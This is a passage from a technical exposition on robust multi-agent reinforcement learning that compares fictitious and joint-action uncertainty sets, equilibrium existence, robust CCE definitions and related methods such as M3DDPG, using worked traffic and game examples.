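The traffic light that lets one vehicle go chooses each vehicle with equal probability. When vehicle 1 is chosen, vehicle 2 waits, so the centre has a blockage probability of 0.25. When vehicle 2 is chosen, vehicle 1 waits, and the probability is also 0.25. If vehicle 1 ignores the light and always goes, its action no longer reveals what vehicle 2 is doing. Vehicle 2 still goes half the time, so the blockage probability at the centre for going rises to 0.525. An agent can therefore move its own centre by changing its behaviour when the policy is correlated, but not when the policies are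 independent.

### One agent's problem when the others are fixed

Once the others' independent policies are fixed, so are agent $i$'s centres, and it faces an ordinary single-agent robust decision problem with a separate ball for each state and action. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s)=\sum_{a_i}\pi_{i,h}(a_i\mid s)\left[\bar r_{i,h}(s,a_i)+T_{\sigma_i}\big(\bar P_{i,h}^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s,a_i),\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}\big)\right],$$

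where $\bar r_{i,h}(s,a_i)$ is the agent's reward averaged over the others' actions. The adversary knows agent $i$'s action when it picks the worst row, but not the actions of the others.

The bracket does not depend on agent $i$'s own policy, so the agent can compute it for each action and pick the action with the highest value. Shi and colleagues prove by backward induction that one policy is a best response from every state and stage. This policy can be deterministic, whereas under sets that are products over states only, even a single agent may have to randomise.

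Suppose both vehicles at the junction use a total variation radius of 0.1 over all next states. Against a vehicle that goes with probability $g$, going is worth $0.95-0.55g$ and waiting is worth $0.9-0.25g$, so going is better when $g<1/6$. The threshold is the same in the simulator, because the adversary lowers the value of each action by 0.1.

### What the moving set covers

The set moves whenever another agent changes its policy. When vehicle 1 goes, it allows for a blockage probability between 0.15 and 0.35 if vehicle 2 always waits, and between 0.7 and 0.9 if vehicle 2 always goes.

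The policies therefore affect whether the real environment lies in the set, because the error in each row is weighted by how often the other agents' actions lead to it. Suppose the real blockage probability is 0.95 when both vehicles go, and the simulator is right about everything else. The error in vehicle 1's average row is then $0.15g$, which is within the radius of 0.1 if vehicle 2 goes at most two thirds of the time.

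Shi and colleagues describe the adversary as an overall environment player that can manipulate the other agents' policies as well as the dynamics. This can be made precise for total variation. Suppose that every real row lies within $\delta$ of the simulator's, and that at every state the others' real distribution over actions lies within $\eta$ of the planned one. Averaging the real rows with the planned weights gives a row within $\delta$ of the centre, and switching to the real weights moves that average by at most $\eta$. A radius of $\delta+\eta$ therefore covers both errors.

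The allowance for the other agents' behaviour has to grow with the number of agents. If nine other agents each depart from their planned policy by 0.01, their joint behaviour can change by almost 0.09.

The protection does not extend to immediate rewards, which the Bellman equation averages over the planned policy. If a change in the other agents' behaviour directly lowers an agent's rewards, that agent's return can fall below the robust value by up to $\eta H$. This does not matter at the junction, where a vehicle's immediate reward depends only on its own action and the current state. But in the fishing game, the officer's rewards depend on what the fisher does, and the punishment count does not affect future payoffs, so a fictitious set gives the officer no protection against a change in the fisher's policy.

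### Existence of a robust Nash equilibrium

Shi and colleagues prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists in games with fictitious sets. For joint-action sets and a finite horizon, existence follows from Nash's theorem because each joint action at a stage has a fixed value. This argument does not carry over to fictitious sets, because an action's value against a mixture of the others' actions is generally not the average of its values against each action in the mixture.

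For example, suppose the next state is worth 1 to vehicle 1 if vehicle 2 turns left and 0 if it turns right, whatever vehicle 1 does. With a radius of 0.1 over all next states, vehicle 1's robust value is 0.9 if vehicle 2 always turns left and 0 if it always turns right. If vehicle 2 turns left half the time, the centre gives each next state a probability of 1/2 and the robust value is 0.4. A table of payoffs for joint actions would give the average of 0.9 and 0, which is 0.45, so no such table can represent this game.

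The proof therefore applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the best responses at every stage, much as in infinite games with a joint-action set. With the continuation values $u_i$ held fixed, agent $i$'s payoff at state $s$ is

$$f_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)\left[\bar r_i(s,a_i)+T_{\sigma_i}\big(\bar P_i^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s,a_i),\,u_i\big)\right].$$

The payoff is linear in the agent's own policy, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. The best responses therefore form a non-empty convex set, as the theorem requires.

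The remaining condition, that limits of best responses are best responses to the limiting policies, holds if each agent's payoff varies continuously with all the policies. For total variation, Shi and colleagues derive continuity from the dual formula, in which the centre enters only through the expected value of capped continuation values. If the centre moves from $p$ to $p'$, then for every cap this expectation changes by at most the spread of the values times the total variation distance, so

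$$\left|T_\sigma(p,u)-T_\sigma(p',u)\right|\le \mathrm{sp}(u)\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,p').$$

The centre in turn moves by no more than the distance between the other agents' old and new distributions over actions, so a small change in policy can change the payoff only a little.

Backward induction then extends the result from a single stage to the whole game, as with a joint-action set.

Shi and colleagues state the theorem for any distance but prove continuity only for total variation. The backups for contamination, Kullback-Leibler, chi-square and Wasserstein balls also vary continuously with the centre, so the same argument works for them. The argument fails for the total variation ball that excludes next states with zero probability under the centre. At the junction, with a radius of 0.1, waiting is worth 1 if vehicle 2 never goes. If vehicle 2 goes with even a tiny probability, a blockage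 has positive probability under the centre, so the adversary can add 0.1 to that probability and the value drops to about 0.9.

With this ball, the junction still has robust equilibria, including one in which both vehicles wait, but other games have none. Suppose a courier chooses between a main road and a shortcut that earns 0.1 immediately. A delivered parcel is worth 1 at the next stage, and a lost one is worth 0. In the simulator, the parcel is lost with probability 0.1 if the courier takes the shortcut while a rival waits there, and is never lost otherwise. The rival earns 1 for correctly guessing the courier's route. The courier's ball has radius 0.2.

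If the rival never waits at the shortcut, the courier expects 1.1 from the shortcut and 1 from the main road, so it takes the shortcut, and the rival would then rather wait there. If the rival waits at the shortcut with any positive probability, the adversary can raise the chance of losing the parcel by 0.2, which makes the shortcut worth less than 0.9. The courier then takes the main road and the rival would rather stay away from the shortcut, so no pair of policies is stable. With a joint-action set that uses the same ball, the game has an equilibrium in which the rival waits at the shortcut one third of the time and the courier takes it half the time. A set whose centre depends on the policies therefore needs a distance with a continuous backup to guarantee an equilibrium, while a fixed set with a finite horizon does not.

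In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), Gai and Shi extend the existence result to games with infinitely many states when the uncertainty sets are total variation balls. They assume that the simulator's averaged rows and rewards are linear in known features, and they replace Kakutani's theorem with Glicksberg's version, which holds in infinite-dimensional spaces.

### A new definition of the robust CCE

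A correlated plan in an ordinary game can be described either as a single policy that correlates the agents' actions or as a lottery that draws a product policy for the agents to follow. The two descriptions are equivalent because the value is linear in the joint policy, and they remain equivalent for a joint-action set within a single stage.

With a fictitious set, they can give different values. In the example with left and right turns, suppose a shared coin toss determines which way vehicle 2 turns. If vehicle 1's set is recentred after each toss, its value is 0.9 or 0, which averages 0.45. If vehicle 2 tosses the coin itself, vehicle 1's value is 0.4, even though vehicle 2 turns left half the time in both cases.

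Shi and colleagues settle this by defining a robust CCE as a distribution $\xi$ over product policies. Each agent's set is centred on the policy that $\xi$ draws, and the agent averages its robust values over the draws. If $\xi$ draws policy $\pi$ with probability $\xi(\pi)$, their condition for a robust CCE is

$$\sum_{\pi}\xi(\pi)\,V_{i,1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{\pi}\xi(\pi)\,\max_{\pi_i'}V_{i,1}^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i},\,\sigma_i}(s).$$

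The condition is much too strong if read literally. Because the maximum is inside the average, the deviating agent can choose a different policy for each draw, as if it saw what the others were about to play. For every drawn policy, the best deviation is worth at least as much as following the plan. The left average can therefore match the right one only if the two values are equal for every policy that $\xi$ draws with positive probability. Since this must hold for every agent and initial state, every such policy would have to be a robust Nash equilibrium.

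The two conditions differ in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A plan that draws each of the four combinations of heads and tails with equal probability is a CCE, because neither player gains by deciding in advance to play heads or tails. But it fails the literal condition, because a player who sees each draw before choosing can always win.

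Shi and colleagues evidently intend the deviating agent to choose one policy before the draw:

$$\sum_{\pi}\xi(\pi)\,V_{i,1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi_i'}\,\sum_{\pi}\xi(\pi)\,V_{i,1}^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i},\,\sigma_i}(s).$$

They say that their definition agrees with the usual CCE when values are linear, which is true only if the maximum is outside the average. In the proof of their learning guarantee, they define the best deviation as a single policy that maximises the average over draws. They also cite results showing that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium is exponential in the number of agents, which would contradict their own polynomial guarantee if they meant the condition literally. Gai and Shi put the maximum outside the average when they define the robust CCE, although they keep the older notation in their learning criterion and in their formula for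 regret.

Under this reading, the traffic light is still a robust CCE for a total variation radius of 0.1 over all next states, with the same robust values as under the joint-action set. This is because the light draws only deterministic policies, so each average is over a single joint action and equals the simulator's row for that action.

The proof also makes an assumption about when the draws happen. The definition draws a policy for all the stages at once and then finds the worst case for it, so the adversary knows which policies the agents will follow later. In the proof, Shi and colleagues instead average the continuation value over the later draws before applying the robust backup. They treat the two results as equal, but averaging first can give a higher value.

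Suppose two next states are equally likely at the centre of the uncertainty set, and a fair draw makes one worth 1 and the other worth 0. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 can lower the expected value from 0.5 to 0.4 if it knows the result of the draw when it chooses the transition. If it doesn't know the result, both states have an expected value of 0.5, so it cannot lower the value. The proof therefore applies to a plan that draws a new policy at each stage, after the adversary has chosen the transition into that stage.

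A robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust CCE in this sense, with a $\xi$ that always draws the same policy, so the existence theorem covers both. However, the linear program for robust CCE with joint-action sets is no longer enough in general, because it assigns probabilities to joint actions without distinguishing a shared signal from an agent's own randomisation.

### Whether people reason this way

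On a poster for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Shi and colleagues also defend the fictitious set as realistic and predictive of human decisions. They write that people often apply a risk-aware measure to the expected outcome of the other players' joint policy. With a joint-action set, the agent instead takes a separate worst case for each joint action and then averages them. Gai and Shi likewise say that the fictitious set matches observations from behavioural economics.

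This argument became more prominent between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the October 2024 preprint, Shi and colleagues describe the set as shaped by the environment and the others' strategies "in a best-response manner", and they mention behavioural economics only briefly elsewhere. In the published abstract of 2025, they instead refer to "the integrated behavior of other agents" and say that behavioural economics inspired the games. On the poster, they call the set "others-integrated", where the preprint mostly uses "policy-induced". The construction is the same, but the newer wording is more accurate because the centre follows the others' policies whether or not these are best responses.

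The preprint's evidence includes Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005). In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but choose an action more often the higher its expected payoff. In the standard model this payoff is a plain average over the others' actions, which partially supports the idea that people average over what others might do. But the model has no risk measure, and without one it makes no difference whether the averaging comes first or last. A good fit between this model and people's choices would therefore not favour either set. The same applies to Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), which the preprint also cites and which also concerns quantal response equilibrium.

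The preprint and Gai and Shi also cite *Narrow Framing and Risk in Games* by Sandomirskiy, Sung, Tamuz and Wincelberg (2024), whose subject is closer to the claim. Evidence that people dislike risk in games would still not be enough to support the claim, because both sets make agents cautious. The claim is about whether people average before or after they allow for risk, and Shi and colleagues describe no experiment that tests which they do.

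In such an experiment, people could choose between two bets that pay 1 or 0 at the next stage. One pays if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays if an opponent, known to turn left half the time, turns left. With a radius of 0.1, both bets are worth 0.40 under a fictitious set, while under a joint-action set the coin bet is worth 0.40 and the bet on the opponent 0.45. People who average over the opponent's actions before taking the worst case should therefore be indifferent, and those who take the worst case for each action before averaging should prefer the bet on the opponent.

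The fictitious set also differs from the behaviour that Shi and colleagues describe, because it allows for uncertainty only in the transitions. It therefore has no effect in a one-stage game, where a person worried about the other agents' actions would still be cautious.

The argument matters less for artificial agents, since their designers choose what they maximise. How people handle risk is relevant if the agents must predict human players, or if an agent acts for someone and should share that person's attitude to risk. In other cases, a designer has better reasons to choose the fictitious set. With a large enough radius, it covers how moderate changes in the other agents' behaviour affect transitions, and Shi and colleagues' algorithm can learn a robust CCE for it with a number of samples that grows with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product.

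## Averaging over the other agents before or after the worst case

With a joint-action set, an agent finds the worst case for each joint action and then averages over what the others might do. With a fictitious set, it averages the simulator's rows first and then finds a single worst case. For the same joint policy and total variation radius, the fictitious set can give a lower value than the joint-action set, but never a higher one.

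To compare them, fix a stage, a state and one action of agent $i$. Let $w_b$ be the planned probability that the others play the joint action $b$, let $p_b$ be the simulator's row when they do, and let $u$ hold the agent's continuation values. The two sets then give

$$\text{joint-action: }\sum_b w_b\,T_\sigma(p_b,u),\qquad \text{fictitious: }T_\sigma(\bar p,u)\quad\text{with}\quad \bar p=\sum_b w_b\,p_b .$$

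The agent's expected immediate reward is the same in both cases.

### Why averaging first lowers the value

Suppose the joint-action adversary replaces each row $p_b$ with a distribution $q_b$ at distance at most $\sigma$. The distance between two averages is at most the average of the distances, so $\sum_b w_b q_b$ lies within $\sigma$ of $\bar p$. The fictitious adversary can therefore choose this average and do at least as much harm:

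$$T_\sigma(\bar p,u)\le\sum_b w_b\,T_\sigma(p_b,u).$$

This inequality means that the robust backup is convex in the row. Wang also derives this convexity from the dual formula, which is a maximum of affine functions of the row.

Wang gives an example with radius 1/2 and two equally likely joint actions, where the first leads with certainty to a state of value 0 and the second to a state of value 1. The joint-action adversary cannot lower the value of the first action, which is already 0, but it lowers the value of the second from 1 to 1/2, so the average is 1/4. If the agent averages first, each state has probability 1/2. The adversary then moves all the probability from the better state to the worse one, and the value is 0.

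Except where a paper is named, the derivations below do not come from the literature. The first shows that no example can have a larger gap, relative to the spread of the continuation values. Let $x_b$ be the probability that the continuation value exceeds some threshold under row $b$, and let $\bar x$ be the average of these probabilities. By the tail formula for the backup, the joint-action adversary leaves an average of $\sum_b w_b(x_b-\sigma)_+$, and the fictitious one leaves $(\bar x-\sigma)_+$. Since $(x-\sigma)_+\le(1-\sigma)x$ for every probability $x$, the difference is at most $(1-\sigma)\bar x-(\bar x-\sigma)_+$, which is largest at $\bar x=\sigma$. Adding up over the thresholds gives

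$$0\le\sum_b w_b\,T_\sigma(p_b,u)-T_\sigma(\bar p,u)\le\sigma(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sp}(u).$$

At a radius of 0.5, the bound is 25 per cent of the spread, which equals the gap in Wang's example. At a radius of 0.1, it is 9 per cent.

The gap can build up over time. Suppose the two equally likely joint actions recur at 100 transitions, where one leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the states have no other effect. The expected total reward in the simulator is 50. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case total is 45 under the joint-action set and 40 under the fictitious set.

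### A lower value for every policy but a safer equilibrium

The inequality holds at every stage, and lower continuation values cannot raise the backup. So, by backward induction, for any fixed joint policy, each agent's robust value is no higher under the fictitious set than under the joint-action set. But the ranking can reverse when the values are compared at an equilibrium computed separately for each set.

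Suppose both vehicles at the junction use a total variation radius of 0.3 over all next states. If the other vehicle goes with probability $g$, a vehicle's robust values are:

| | Joint-action set | Fictitious set |
|---|---|---|
| Going | 0.75 − 0.45g | 0.75 − 0.55g |
| Waiting | 0.70 − 0.25g | 0.70 − 0.25g |

The formula for going under the fictitious set holds until $g$ reaches about 0.82, where the adversary has made a blockage certain.

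The sets differ because the junction stays clear with probability 0.2 when both vehicles go. The joint-action adversary can therefore use only 0.2 of its 0.3 in that row, and it cannot use the remaining 0.1 in other rows. This makes the other vehicle's decision to go look less harmful than it does under the fictitious set.

Both sets have an equilibrium in which the vehicles randomise independently. With the fictitious set, each vehicle goes with probability 1/6, as in the simulator, and with the joint-action set, each goes with probability 1/4. In the simulator, the higher probability raises the chance of a blockage from about 9 to 14 per cent. The equilibrium with the fictitious set also has the higher robust value, 0.66 against 0.64, even though its adversary is stronger.

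The equilibria in which one vehicle goes and the other waits are the same under both sets. More generally, whatever the distance, a deterministic joint policy is a robust Nash equilibrium under one set exactly when it is one under the other. When the other agents' policies are deterministic, each of an agent's actions leads to a single row, so there is nothing to average, even if the agent deviates.

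### One error budget for all the others' actions

The extra pessimism has a simple interpretation. The joint-action adversary may change each row by at most $\sigma$. The fictitious adversary may change some rows by more than $\sigma$, as long as the average change, weighted by how often the others are expected to play each joint action, is at most $\sigma$:

$$\{q:\mathrm{TV}(q,\bar p)\le\sigma\}=\Big\{\sum_b w_b\,q_b:\ \sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{TV}(q_b,p_b)\le\sigma\Big\}.$$

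One inclusion follows from the argument above. If the rows change by at most $\sigma$ on average, their average changes by at most $\sigma$, so every distribution on the right belongs to the ball on the left.

For the other inclusion, take a distribution $q$ at distance $\delta\le\sigma$ from $\bar p$. If $\delta=0$, the rows need no change. Otherwise, let $f(s)$ be the fraction of the probability $\bar p(s)$ that has to be removed from state $s$ to turn $\bar p$ into $q$, and let $g$ be the distribution over states according to which the removed mass is put back. Remove the same fraction $f(s)$ of the probability of $s$ in every row. Row $b$ then loses a total of $m_b=\sum_s f(s)\,p_b(s)$, which goes back into the row according to $g$:

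$$q_b(s)=(1-f(s))\,p_b(s)+m_b\,g(s).$$

No state both loses and gains probability, so $q_b$ is at distance $m_b$ from $p_b$. The average of the $m_b$ is $\sum_s f(s)\,\bar p(s)=\delta$, which is within the budget. The average of the new rows is $(1-f(s))\,\bar p(s)+\delta g(s)=q(s)$, as required.

In Wang's example, the fictitious adversary leaves the row that leads to the worse state unchanged. It changes the other row completely, a distance of 1, which counts as 1/2 toward its limit because that row has weight 1/2.

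The fictitious adversary can use its whole budget on the outcomes that lower the value most, and distorting the outcomes of another agent's rare action takes little of that budget. Suppose a delivery robot gets a routine job worth 1 with probability 0.9, and a partner hands it a special job worth 10 with probability 0.1. A failed job is worth 0, and the robot's expected value in the simulator is 1.9. With a radius of 0.1, the joint-action adversary makes each kind of job fail 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the value to 1.71. The fictitious adversary makes every special job fail and leaves the routine ones alone, which lowers it to 0.9.

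The joint-action set would need a radius of about 0.53 to reach the same value. With that radius, the robot would have to expect more than half of its routine jobs to fail as well, so raising the joint-action radius is a poor substitute for a shared budget.

This effect can become stronger as the number of agents grows, because each joint action of the others tends to become less likely. If nine other agents each choose between two actions at random, there are 512 equally likely combinations. With a radius of 0.1, a fictitious adversary can completely replace the rows of 51 of them. If good outcomes for an agent always follow those 51 combinations and never follow any others, they never occur in the worst case under the fictitious set, but still occur 90 per cent as often as in the simulator under a joint-action set.

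Each member of the fictitious set gives a distribution over next states for each of the agent's own actions, so it does not by itself describe an environment for all the agents. The derivation of the equality shows that each member comes from a full transition kernel when the other agents keep to their planned policies. An agent's robust value is therefore a lower bound on its value under those policies in every real environment whose rows are wrong by at most $\sigma$ on average over the other agents' actions, at each stage and state and for each of the agent's own actions. Rows for joint actions that the others never play can be wrong by any amount.

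These kernels form a product over states in which the rows at one state share budgets. The s-rectangular sets that McMahan and colleagues study have the same structure, but their sets stay fixed, while the budgets here depend on the other agents' policies. Each of the agent's own actions also has a separate budget, so the adversary cannot move unused budget from one action to another.

### Changes in the other agents' behaviour

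If the simulator is right, a fictitious total variation ball of radius $\sigma$ covers the effect on transitions of any change of up to $\sigma$ in the others' joint behaviour. The joint-action set does not always cover such a change. In the earlier vehicle example, the next state is worth 1 if the other vehicle turns left and 0 if it turns right. The other vehicle turns left half the time in the simulator but only 40 per cent of the time in deployment, so the real expected value is 0.40. With a radius of 0.1, the fictitious set gives a guaranteed minimum of 0.40, but the joint-action set gives 0.45, which is higher than the real value. The joint-action guarantee fails even though every row in the simulator is correct, because the other vehicle changed its policy.

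The fictitious set often covers changes in the others' behaviour that are larger than its radius, because their different actions may have similar effects. If the rows $p_b$ are all within $\kappa$ of each other, a change of $\eta$ in the others' behaviour moves the average row by at most $\kappa\eta$. At the junction, when vehicle 1 goes, vehicle 2's choice changes the probability of a blockage by 0.55, so a radius of 0.1 covers a change of up to 0.18 in vehicle 2's probability of going. When vehicle 1 waits, the same radius covers a change of up to 0.4.

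For Kullback-Leibler balls, the other agents' behaviour can matter even more. In the example with the two turns, both simulator rows are deterministic, so a Kullback-Leibler adversary cannot change either one, and the joint-action value stays at 0.5 for any finite radius. After averaging, both next states have positive probability. The fictitious set then treats the other vehicle's randomness as noise in the environment, and a radius of 0.1 lowers the value to about 0.28.

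This can be stated exactly for total variation, Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls. Suppose the adversary may replace the planned joint distribution of the others' actions and the next state with any distribution at a distance of at most $\sigma$ from it. The next-state distributions it can produce are exactly those in the fictitious ball. Ignoring the others' actions cannot increase the distance, so every distribution it produces is in the ball. Conversely, the adversary can produce any distribution in the ball by changing the next-state probabilities while keeping the planned probabilities of the others' actions given each next state. The joint distribution is then as far from the planned one as the new next-state distribution is from the average row. With total variation, the adversary can always produce the same next-state distributions by changing only the transitions, but with Kullback-Leibler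 it may have to change the others' behaviour, as it does in the example.

The fictitious set is too pessimistic about the other agents in one respect. It lets the adversary change their behaviour differently for each action the agent might take, although the agents choose simultaneously. Suppose two vehicles each pick one of two lanes, and the next state is worth 1 to vehicle 1 if they pick different lanes and 0 if they pick the same one. Vehicle 2 is expected to pick each lane half the time. With a radius of 0.1, the fictitious set gives vehicle 1 a value of 0.4 in either lane, because the adversary can raise the probability that vehicle 2 picks the same lane to 0.6. A real vehicle 2 might favour one lane, but it could not match its preference to vehicle 1's choice. If vehicle 1 picked each lane with equal probability, it would get 0.5 on average however vehicle 2 behaved, but the fictitious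 set still gives this policy a value of 0.4.

### Rewards that depend on what the others do

The fictitious set does not protect immediate rewards from changes in the others' behaviour, because the Bellman equation of Shi and colleagues averages those rewards under the planned policy. Suppose the vehicle in the two-turn example receives the reward of 1 immediately instead of at the next state. Both sets then give it a value of 0.5 at any radius. If the other vehicle turns left only 40 per cent of the time, the real return is 0.4, so neither set's guarantee holds.

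A designer can make the guarantee cover such rewards by recording each agent's reward in the next state and giving it one stage later. This adds a stage to the game but changes no agent's total reward. With a radius of 0.1, the fictitious value then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the joint-action value falls to 0.45. Two versions of a game that are equivalent in the simulator can therefore lead to different robust games, depending on when agents receive their rewards.

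Recording the rewards enlarges the state space. It also lets an adversary that may use any next state record a poor reward that no joint action would have produced. For example, if an agent always earns 1 in one state but can earn 0 in another, the adversary can record a 0 after the first state too.

### When the order does not matter

The two sets give the same backup when the other agents' policies are deterministic. They also give the same backup at a radius of zero, where it is an ordinary expected value, and at a total variation radius of 1 over all next states, where it equals the lowest continuation value.

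For total variation radii in between, the tail formula implies that the two values agree for a given set of rows exactly when, at all but finitely many thresholds, either all the rows exceed the threshold with probability at least $\sigma$ or all do so with probability at most $\sigma$. Rows that the others' policy never reaches are excluded. Every row gives the junction at least a 0.2 chance of staying clear, so the two values agree there at any radius up to 0.2.

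Contamination sets agree at every radius, because the backup $(1-R)pu+R\,u_{\min}$ is linear in the row apart from a constant, and so

$$\sum_b w_b\big[(1-R)\,p_b u+R\,u_{\min}\big]=(1-R)\,\bar p u+R\,u_{\min}.$$

Jiao and Li rely on this in their proofs. They define a joint-action set but apply the worst case to rows they have already averaged over the agents' policies. Averaging first also avoids a difficulty in learning that Wang attributes to the convexity of total variation backups.

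Despite this agreement, a contamination set need not cover the same changes in the others' behaviour as a fictitious total variation ball. A contamination set with parameter $R$ covers any change in which no joint action of the others loses more than a fraction $R$ of its planned probability. If the other vehicle turns left 40 per cent of the time instead of 50, that action has lost a fifth of its planned probability, so the set covers the change only if $R$ is at least 0.2. At $R=0.1$, the set gives a value of 0.45 and its guarantee fails, as the joint-action total variation guarantee does.

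### Faults in particular rows and drift in an agent's situation

A joint-action set suits a designer who can bound the simulator's error for each joint action. Suppose tests at a real junction show that the simulated probability of a blockage is off by at most 0.1 when both vehicles go, and is accurate otherwise. The designer can put a ball of radius 0.1 around the row for that joint action and leave the other rows fixed. The standard definition uses one radius per agent, but the robust Bellman equation works just as well with a different radius for each row. A fictitious set cannot target this row, because its single ball doesn't distinguish errors by joint action.

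The fictitious set is better suited to a drift in the agent's overall situation. For example, traffic may become denser after the simulator is built, so that other drivers yield less often and a vehicle that chooses to go ends up at a blocked junction more often. The vehicle's records may show how often this happens but not what the other drivers did. Such records can help estimate the average row at the centre of the fictitious set, but not the error in any individual row.

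In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi defend the fictitious set on similar grounds, as a response to the total uncertainty that the other agents create, in contrast to treating the uncertainty agent by agent. But the joint-action set doesn't treat it agent by agent either, since it has a ball for each combination of all the agents' actions and doesn't divide the radius among the agents.

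The choice between the two sets is harder when the simulator has a severe fault in a rarely used row. Suppose the simulator is wrong by 0.5 when another agent takes one particular action, and exact otherwise. If that agent takes the action 10 per cent of the time, the average error is at most 0.05, and a fictitious set of that radius is enough. A joint-action set with the same radius for every joint action would need a radius of 0.5. However, if the other agent takes the action half the time at equilibrium, the fictitious set may need a radius of 0.25. The designer has to choose the radius before finding the equilibrium, and so before knowing how often the other agent will take that action.

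## Uncertainty about the other agents' policies, rewards and observations

Joint-action and fictitious sets both express uncertainty as a range of next-state distributions. But a deployed system can also fail even when the simulator's physics is right, because another agent acts differently than in training, a reward is wrong or a sensor reports a false state. Other formulations directly model uncertainty in the policies, rewards or observations.

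### Training against harmful changes in the others' actions

An agent that learns to beat its training opponents may do much worse once they change their strategies. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with an algorithm called M3DDPG. It extends MADDPG, which gives each agent a policy network and a value network $Q_i$. The policy network takes the agent's own observation as input, while the value network also takes every agent's action and is used only during training.

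M3DDPG trains the value network towards the target

$$y=r_i+\gamma\min_{a'_{-i}}Q_i(x',a'_i,a'_{-i}),$$

where $x'$ describes the next state and $a'_i$ is the agent's own next action. The agent therefore values each situation as if the others will take the actions that harm it most. Littman's minimax Q-learning had introduced such a minimum in 1994. Li and colleagues use it to make policies robust.

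Computing the minimum exactly is intractable with neural networks and continuous actions. M3DDPG instead starts from the others' current actions and moves each one a single step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest. The formal objective lets the others take any action, but in practice the step size $\alpha$ limits how far they move from their current actions. With $\alpha=0$, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG.

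Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four small simulated games that mix cooperation and competition, such as a chase between predators and prey. In every game, the normal agents scored highest when M3DDPG had trained them and MADDPG had trained their adversary, and lowest when the algorithms were swapped. In a harder test, they froze the trained agents and trained a new adversary solely to lower the agents' reward. The M3DDPG agents earned higher rewards than the MADDPG agents in all four games.

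The single step finds only locally harmful behaviour, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge and *ROMAX* (2021) criticises. Suppose a robot's value falls slightly if its partner brakes earlier than expected, rises slightly if the partner brakes a little later, and collapses if the delay exceeds half a second, because the two collide. A small step from the expected action that lowers the robot's value moves towards earlier braking, so it never reaches the collision.

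*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) reports that the minimax objective is too pessimistic in fully cooperative tasks and in some mixed ones. Li and colleagues, however, found that small perturbations of teammates' actions improved the learned policies further. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on the size of the perturbation, which has to be tuned in M3DDPG.

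### A ball around the others' equilibrium policies

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, limit the departure explicitly. They study one-shot games in which each agent $i$ considers every distribution $\nu$ over the others' joint actions that lies close to the policies they play at equilibrium:

$$\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\pi_{-i})=\{\nu : W(\nu,\pi_{-i})\le\varepsilon\}.$$

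Here $W$ is a Wasserstein distance between distributions over actions. A joint policy is a strategically robust equilibrium if, for every agent,

$$\pi_i\in\arg\max_{\pi_i'}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\pi_{-i})}\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\pi_i',\,a_{-i}\sim\nu}\big[r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is a Nash equilibrium. At a large enough radius, each agent plays a security strategy, which maximises its worst-case payoff over the other agents' possible policies.

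The designer can choose the distance between actions so that braking late is closer to braking early than not braking is. If all distinct actions are at distance 1, the ball is a total variation ball. Lanzetti and colleagues reject Kullback-Leibler balls because these exclude any action the other agents never take at equilibrium.

One of their examples is an inspection game between a worker and an employer. The payoffs, with the worker's first, are:

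| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Worker works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

Let $x$ be the probability of shirking and $y$ the probability of an inspection, and let the uncertainty sets be total variation balls of radius $\varepsilon$. The worst change for the worker is always more inspection, so shirking is worth $10(1-y-\varepsilon)$ and working is worth 5. The worker is indifferent when $y=1/2-\varepsilon$. The worst change for the employer is always more shirking, so inspecting is worth $-5(x+\varepsilon)$ and not inspecting is worth $5-15(x+\varepsilon)$. The employer is indifferent when $x=1/2-\varepsilon$. For any radius below 1/2, these two probabilities form the only equilibrium.

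At a radius of 0.1, shirking and inspection each have a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, because each player allows for the other taking the harmful action with a probability 0.1 higher than in equilibrium. If both players keep to the equilibrium, the worker's payoff rises from 5 to 5.4 and the employer's from −2.5 to −1.4, but their guaranteed payoffs are still 5 and −2.5. Above a radius of 1/2, the employer always inspects even though the worker always works, and their payoffs are 5 and 0.

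Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification" and find it in several other games, but do not prove it in general. It cannot occur in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, where the strategically robust equilibria are the same as the ordinary equilibria at every radius. An equilibrium policy in such a game already guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. Uncertainty about transitions, by contrast, can break the zero-sum property.

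In another example, a vehicle can maintain its speed, slow down or stop while a family decides whether to cross the road. In one Nash equilibrium, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits. If the family crossed instead, the vehicle would lose 50 and the family 100. This equilibrium disappears at a radius of 0.03. At radii between 0.11 and 0.65, the vehicle slows down and the family waits in the only equilibrium. From 0.66, the vehicle stops and the family still waits.

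A ball around the other agents' policies covers changes in their behaviour, including correlated ones. Unlike the fictitious set, it also guards against the effect of those changes on immediate rewards. It keeps the agents' moves simultaneous, so picking each lane with equal probability still has a value of 0.5 in the earlier two-lane example. However, it does not cover errors in the model of the environment's dynamics.

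### Aversion to the risk that others create

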